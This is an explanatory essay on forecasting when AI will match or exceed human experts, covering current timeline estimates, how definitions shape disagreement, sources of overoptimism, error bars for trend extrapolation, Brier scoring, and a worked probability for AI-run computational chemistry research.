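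Because some questions are still open, cautious forecasts will be overrepresented among the long-range forecasts that have failed so far. Someone who predicts that a capability is at least ten years away can be proved wrong next month, but someone who predicts it within ten years can't be proved wrong until the ten years are up. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) complain more broadly in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

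### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts range from next year to the next century, but they cover different things. The table lists the main ones. The panel's answer comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026. The dates for Metaculus, a public forecasting site, come from its question list of late July.

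| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" passes a set of ability tests | August 2028 |
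| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" passes a stricter set | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Several of these forecasts depend on assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on most of its members agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, which the panel considers 80% likely. Its overall chance of such AI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%), and its unconditional median would be later.

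The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot. Its timelines lengthened during 2025. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher, the first milestone in the table, would arrive before 2029. Three months later, all the authors thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

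METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the last change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret it to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even in their fastest model. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

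Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. One extrapolates the recent improvement in "research taste" (the ability to choose promising experiments) and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. Their main model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up. It gives a later date if the futures must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

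The agreement between these methods is not very reassuring, because most of them rely on data from one company. In August, the project became more confident because three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, but its forecasts changed sharply within three months. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the new dates are too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

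### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

The 69-year gap in the survey of AI researchers shows how much wording can matter. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation depends on businesses adopting AI as well as on AI being able to do the work. They add that reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even if the definition stays the same. (Language models drafted most of their report, and RAND's researchers checked it.) On Metaculus, the stricter definition adds about four years.

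A loose definition can also turn a failed forecast into a nearly correct one. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. His company missed the deadline, but the systems that wrote Lean proofs of open problems in 2026 would probably meet his definition, although few people would call them AGI on that basis.

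Forecasters also disagree when the definition is nearly the same. Half the respondents to the 2025 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, while the AI researchers' median for much the same milestone was 2047. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were both asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance.

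Definitions can't explain the widest gap between current forecasts either. The AI Futures Project gives a chance of around one half that AI will beat top experts before 2028. The expert panel sets a lower bar, requiring AI to beat only the 90th-percentile professional, yet its median expert places that in 2050. Some of the gap comes from timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. The project also assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the panel's question resolves only when most of its members agree. But none of these differences is likely to account for more than twenty years, so the two groups must disagree about how fast AI will improve.

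None of the forecasts in the table is about a single science. AI that surpassed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also surpass virologists and number theorists, but it could surpass either group years before it met that broader standard. The panel's date of 2050 is therefore compatible with AI surpassing experts in several sciences by 2030. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would show only that AI had surpassed experts in AI research.

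## How forecasters should correct for overoptimism

Overoptimism means expecting a capability sooner than it arrives, whether or not anyone wants it. It usually comes from particular steps in a forecaster's reasoning, so a forecaster who finds the faulty step can correct it without distorting the rest of the forecast.

### Where overoptimism comes from

One common mistake is to choose the steepest available series. The steepest of several noisy measures is usually steep partly by luck. Published doubling times for the time horizon range from 3.6 to about seven months, and the shortest gives the most striking forecast. Suppose five indexes measure the same progress, which is really ten points a year, and each is typically wrong by two points. The highest of the five will show about 12.3 points on average. Over four years, a forecaster who relied on it would overestimate progress by about nine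 points, or nearly two extra doublings of the time horizon by the rule of thumb that Naam cites.

The choice of starting date for a trend can also make a forecast too optimistic. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year on their capability index before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Over four years, the faster rate adds about 1.35 more units, which their formula converts to a time horizon 145 times longer. The later starting date may be the right one, since reasoning models arrived in the same year. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Forecasters should therefore have a separate reason to believe in an acceleration before projecting it. The choice of date can also make a forecast too cautious. A trend line ending in September 2024, just before reasoning models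 appeared, slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

A third mistake is to go straight from a test score to "better than chemists", which assumes that ability on the test carries over completely to the work.

Forecasters also rely on sources with an interest in the answer. Sarma and colleagues note that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the released model, to a public leaderboard. They add that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report. People can also mislead themselves. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason to distrust staff estimates of their own productivity. Interested sources can be right, as OpenAI was about many of its mathematical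 results, so forecasters should consider whether anyone else can check a claim. Outsiders can't check much of the METR study that Anthropic redacted.

Finally, forecasters forget that several conditions must all hold. A forecast might require that companies keep buying chips, that algorithms keep improving, that ability carries over to untidy work, that models report their results honestly, and that they learn to choose good problems. If each has an 85% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is:

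0.85^5 ≈ 44%

A forecast that requires five conditions, each 85% likely, has only a 44% chance of coming true if the conditions are independent. But meeting one condition can make others more likely, since the same money funds both chips and algorithms, so the true chance lies somewhere between 44% and 85%. Forecasters can also be too pessimistic if they examine only one route to a goal. If AI could reach it by three independent routes with a 25% chance each, the chance that at least one works would be 58%.

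### Why shading every forecast is a poor remedy

The simplest correction is to make every date later or lower every probability. This works if all the errors are in the same direction, but past forecasts of AI were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. If a forecaster's dates are two years too early on half the questions and two years too late on the other half, adding two years to every date makes half of them exactly right and the rest four years late. The average absolute error is still two years, and the average squared error doubles from 4 to 8.

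Lowering forecasts to correct for overoptimism would have made some recent ones worse. The expert panel's median forecast for hard programming problems was already far too low, and lowering it would have increased the error. The spread of the panel's forecasts was more informative than the median. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%.

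A uniform correction makes sense for one type of question if the forecaster has a measured bias on it. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in software and overestimated progress on machines that people had to build, so their forecasts for the two needed opposite corrections.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

Nobody can score the forecast "AI will exceed chemists by 2030", because people could argue indefinitely about whether it came true. A better question for computational chemistry is whether, by 31 December 2030, specialists who don't know who ran each project will rate AI-run projects at least as highly, on average, as those run by established researchers.

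That wording leaves several terms undefined. "AI-run" could mean that people supply a field, a budget and computers, then leave the AI to choose the problem and finish the work. "Established researchers" could mean people who have led published projects for ten years and have the same budget as the AI. The specialists should see every project in the same format, since the writing style might reveal who wrote it. The question covers research as a whole, including the choice of problem. If people chose the problems, it would cover only set tasks, and the probability would be higher.

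The question also needs a rule for near ties. With 40 projects on each side, and scores out of ten that typically vary by two points, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.45 points between the averages. An AI exactly as good as the researchers would score below them half the time. A rule that allowed it to trail by up to half a point would let it pass about 87% of the time.

AI can only be shown to exceed experts if somebody runs the comparison. If AI has a 50% chance of passing a test, but there is only a 60% chance that anyone runs it, the chance of a recorded pass is 30%. Forecasters can separate these two uncertainties by asking whether AI would pass if someone ran the test. Tying a question to one existing measure is also risky. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure", and a test that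 everyone uses in 2026 may have no new results by 2030.

### Averaging over growth curves

Past data can't settle which growth curve is right, so a forecaster should use several. The result depends heavily on which quantity the forecaster averages. Extrapolating from 40 hours gives a time horizon in December 2030 of about 400,000 hours on a fast curve and 4,600 on a slower one. A third curve might level off at 200 hours, well above the ceilings of Ge and colleagues. The average of these three horizons is about 135,000 hours, or 67 working years. Nearly all of that comes from the fast curve, so averaging horizons hardly corrects for overoptimism.

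It is better to average the probabilities across the curves. A forecaster might give the horizon a 95% chance of passing one working year on the fast curve, 70% on the slower one and 5% on the one that levels off. With equal weights, the average is 57%. Giving half the weight to the slower curve and a quarter to each of the others raises it only to 60%, so the exact weights matter less than including all three curves.

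The weights should depend on how well each type of curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to, because a close fit to old data doesn't show whether extra flexibility helps or hurts. Fithian used this method on a related problem, how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR had fitted a separate flexible curve to each AI system, but these curves predicted the held-out data no better than a simpler formula. A single flexible curve shared by all the systems did better.

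Averaging curves reduces error only if their errors differ. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of r, the squared error of their average is (1 + r)/2 times that of either one. With no correlation it halves, but with a correlation of 0.9 it falls by only 5%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily over time, with Wright's law, in which they fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws gave errors in the same direction and of similar size. Two curves fitted to METR's data probably also have similar errors. Adding a forecast based on chips and spending, or on records of real work, would help more than adding a second curve.

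### Widening the interval with distance

Forecasts become less certain as they look further ahead, and for trends there is a formula for how fast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat a technology as improving at a steady average rate with a random surprise each year. If a forecaster estimates the rate from m past years and projects it τ years ahead, then:

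error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, and the variance is the average squared error. The τ term reflects accumulating surprises, since each year adds K² to the variance. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate. An average of m noisy years has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and therefore the variance by τ².

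The table gives the typical error (the square root of the variance) as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | 3 past years | 7 past years | 14 past years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Suppose a time horizon is now 40 hours and has doubled about twice a year for seven years, which is close to METR's long-run rate. Suppose also that growth in a single year typically differs from that average by one doubling (K). The central forecast for four years ahead is then eight more doublings, to about 10,000 hours, or five working years. The typical error is 2.5 doublings either way, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the horizon will be between 0.9 and 29 working years.

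Even that range is probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, each using only the preceding few years of costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the variance in the example widens the range to between 0.4 and 60 working years.

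The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past years. This factor is 1.5 with seven years and infinite with three, so the fast growth since 2024 is too recent to give a reliable interval by this method. They also found that faster-improving technologies had bigger surprises, typically about three-quarters of the yearly improvement. AI's time horizon has grown faster than any technology in their data improved, but if the same ratio held, K would be about 1.5 doublings instead of one.

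By comparison, errors in estimating AI's present level matter little over four years. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for errors in human completion times, or 1.2 doublings. Including this raises the typical forecast error from 1.1 to 1.6 doublings one year ahead, but only from 2.5 to 2.8 four years ahead.

### Adjusting for the gap between tests and work

Forecasters can adjust for the gap between tests and real work by expressing it in doublings of the time horizon and treating its size as uncertain. Suppose the horizon is most likely eight times shorter on real research than on tests, but could plausibly be anywhere from two to 32 times shorter. The gap is then most likely three doublings, with a plausible range of one to five.

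A forecaster might estimate the probability that, by December 2030, AI will complete research projects of three working months, or 500 hours, at least half the time. Reaching 500 hours from 40 takes 3.6 doublings. The earlier example forecast eight, with a typical error of 2.5, which makes success about 96% likely if AI does as well on real work as on tests. Subtracting three doublings for the gap between tests and real work leaves five, and uncertainty about that gap raises the typical error to 3.2. Together, these changes lower the probability to 66%.

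This assumes that the gap stays the same. If Naam is right that ability at real work grows more slowly, the forecaster should lower the growth rate as well. At 1.5 doublings a year instead of two, the probability falls to 42%. The correction for the gap can outweigh every other correction in the forecast, but estimating its size requires data that few companies publish. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

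### Comparing with a reference class

A reference class is a group of similar past cases that shows how often a forecast of this kind comes true. For forecasts based on trends, a useful class is the 53 technologies studied by Farmer and Lafond, who found no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead. This record gives no reason to adjust a four-year trend forecast downwards. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

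But they dropped 13 technologies that hadn't improved significantly over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would last, so excluding those technologies makes trends look more dependable than they were. The data also measure costs, while the forecast here is about ability.

A forecaster shouldn't adopt a date just because an expert gave it. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Neither finding shows that current experts are too optimistic.

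Results can depend heavily on which reference class forecasters choose. Forecasts that AI would beat a written test within four years have come true repeatedly in recent years, while forecasts that AI would take over the main work of a profession have not. Forecasters should choose the class before they look up how often its forecasts came true, because otherwise they can pick whichever one supports the answer they already have.

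### Recording and scoring the forecast

Forecasters should write down the probability, the date and the reasons, then work out the Brier score once the outcome is known. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

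The expected Brier score is the sum of unavoidable uncertainty and a penalty for forecasting something other than the true probability. If an event has a 50% chance, a forecaster who says 50% expects to score 0.25, while one who says 80% or 20% expects a worse score of 0.34.

Forecasters can learn almost nothing about their bias from one result. Someone who gives a 60% probability on each of 50 questions expects 30 events. If the true probability is 50%, about 25 will happen, but chance alone often moves the count by three or four. With 200 independent questions, the shortfall would be about 20 and chance would typically move the count by about seven, so the bias would be visible. Few questions about 2030 will have answers soon, so forecasters need many smaller ones that resolve in 2027 and 2028, such as whether an agent will pass every check on one of the 15 open problems from US laboratories.

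Forecasters can look for bias in their revisions before they know the outcome. Their revisions should go up about as often as down, so someone who keeps moving a date earlier, year after year, should have moved it further the first time. A single large revision is weaker evidence of a mistake, because even good forecasters are sometimes surprised. thezvi was therefore too strict in arguing, after METR's report on Anthropic, that anyone making a major update had previously made a mistake.

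### A worked forecast

We can now give a numerical estimate for the question about computational chemistry. The inputs below are illustrative judgements, except for the 64% chance that the trend holds. We calculated that figure by applying the rule that a trend's age indicates how long it will last to a seven-year-old trend over four years.

Suppose AI has a 70% chance of matching established researchers in the blinded comparison if the trend holds. The estimate for three-month projects was 66%, so 70% is plausible, though it makes little allowance for the difficulty of choosing good problems. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, so even at Anthropic, AI is still far from running whole projects.

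If the trend breaks, suppose the chance is 25%. It isn't zero, because growth might slow only after AI had become good enough, or the break might be upwards. The overall probability is:

0.64 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.448 + 0.090 ≈ 54%

The next table changes one input at a time. The range for the chance that the trend holds comes from counting the trend's age from either 2024 or 2012. The other ranges are judgements.

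| Input | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 40% | 43% | 78% | 60% |
| Success if it holds | 45% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| Success if it breaks | 10% | 48% | 40% | 59% |

The forecast depends most on the chance of success if the trend holds. Raising that input by ten points raises the forecast by 6.4 points, compared with 4.5 for the chance that the trend holds and 3.6 for the chance of success if it breaks. Better evidence about whether long tasks prepare AI for research would therefore improve this forecast more than equally good evidence about the growth rate. The forecast is 24% with all three inputs at their low values and 79% with all three at their high values. A forecaster who reports 54% should also report that range, because the inputs are uncertain.

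The same method gives very different forecasts at other levels of comparison. Suppose the question is whether AI will outscore typical PhD holders on new, private written questions in chemistry. AI has already done this on some tests, so the forecast depends little on whether the trend continues. With a 98% chance if the trend holds and a 95% chance if it breaks, the forecast is 97%.

For laboratory work, the comparison might have AI and experienced chemists each direct a trained technician through a project. AI agents have a much shorter track record in this work, and slow experiments limit how often they can learn from results. If the chances are 35% if the trend continues and 10% if it doesn't, the forecast is 26%. Someone could therefore accept the same assumptions about growth and still answer "almost certainly", "perhaps" or "probably not", depending on the kind of chemistry.

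### Separating probability from precaution

A probability of 54% doesn't determine what anyone should do, because preparing too early and preparing too late have different costs. Suppose preparation costs C and prevents a loss of L if the capability arrives. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

A government that could spend 1 unit on testing dangerous models to prevent a loss of 10 should do so if the probability that AI will exceed human experts is above 10%. A university that would give up 6 units by replacing its doctoral training in computational chemistry, to avoid a loss of 10, should wait until the probability is above 60%. At 54%, the government should act and the university should wait. Both decisions would be the same at 40%, so neither institution needs to settle which forecast is right before deciding.

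Sarma and colleagues argue that companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards if AI arrives before governments are ready, but that governments that prepare too early may discourage useful research or impose rules that only large companies can afford. The harms of acting early are easy to overlook because nobody can count the discoveries that people never tried to make. They also warn that arguing from the unequal harms of the two mistakes can justify almost any spending, since a large enough imagined loss makes even a tiny probability seem decisive. A planner therefore has to estimate how much of the loss the preparation would prevent.

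Some preparations, such as training people to evaluate AI systems, are useful on any timeline. For others, Sarma and colleagues suggest waiting for different kinds of evidence. Safety measures should respond to models' demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter plausible timelines. Help for workers can respond to measured job losses, though governments have to set up the programmes years earlier. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that planners reconsider longer timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. But they doubt that such thresholds should trigger action automatically, because AI has passed many impressive milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

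Building this caution into the probability, by saying 80% instead of 54% because being late would be worse, can distort other people's decisions. The government in the example would act either way. But 80% is above the university's threshold, so the university would replace its doctoral training because of a danger that had nothing to do with its own decision.
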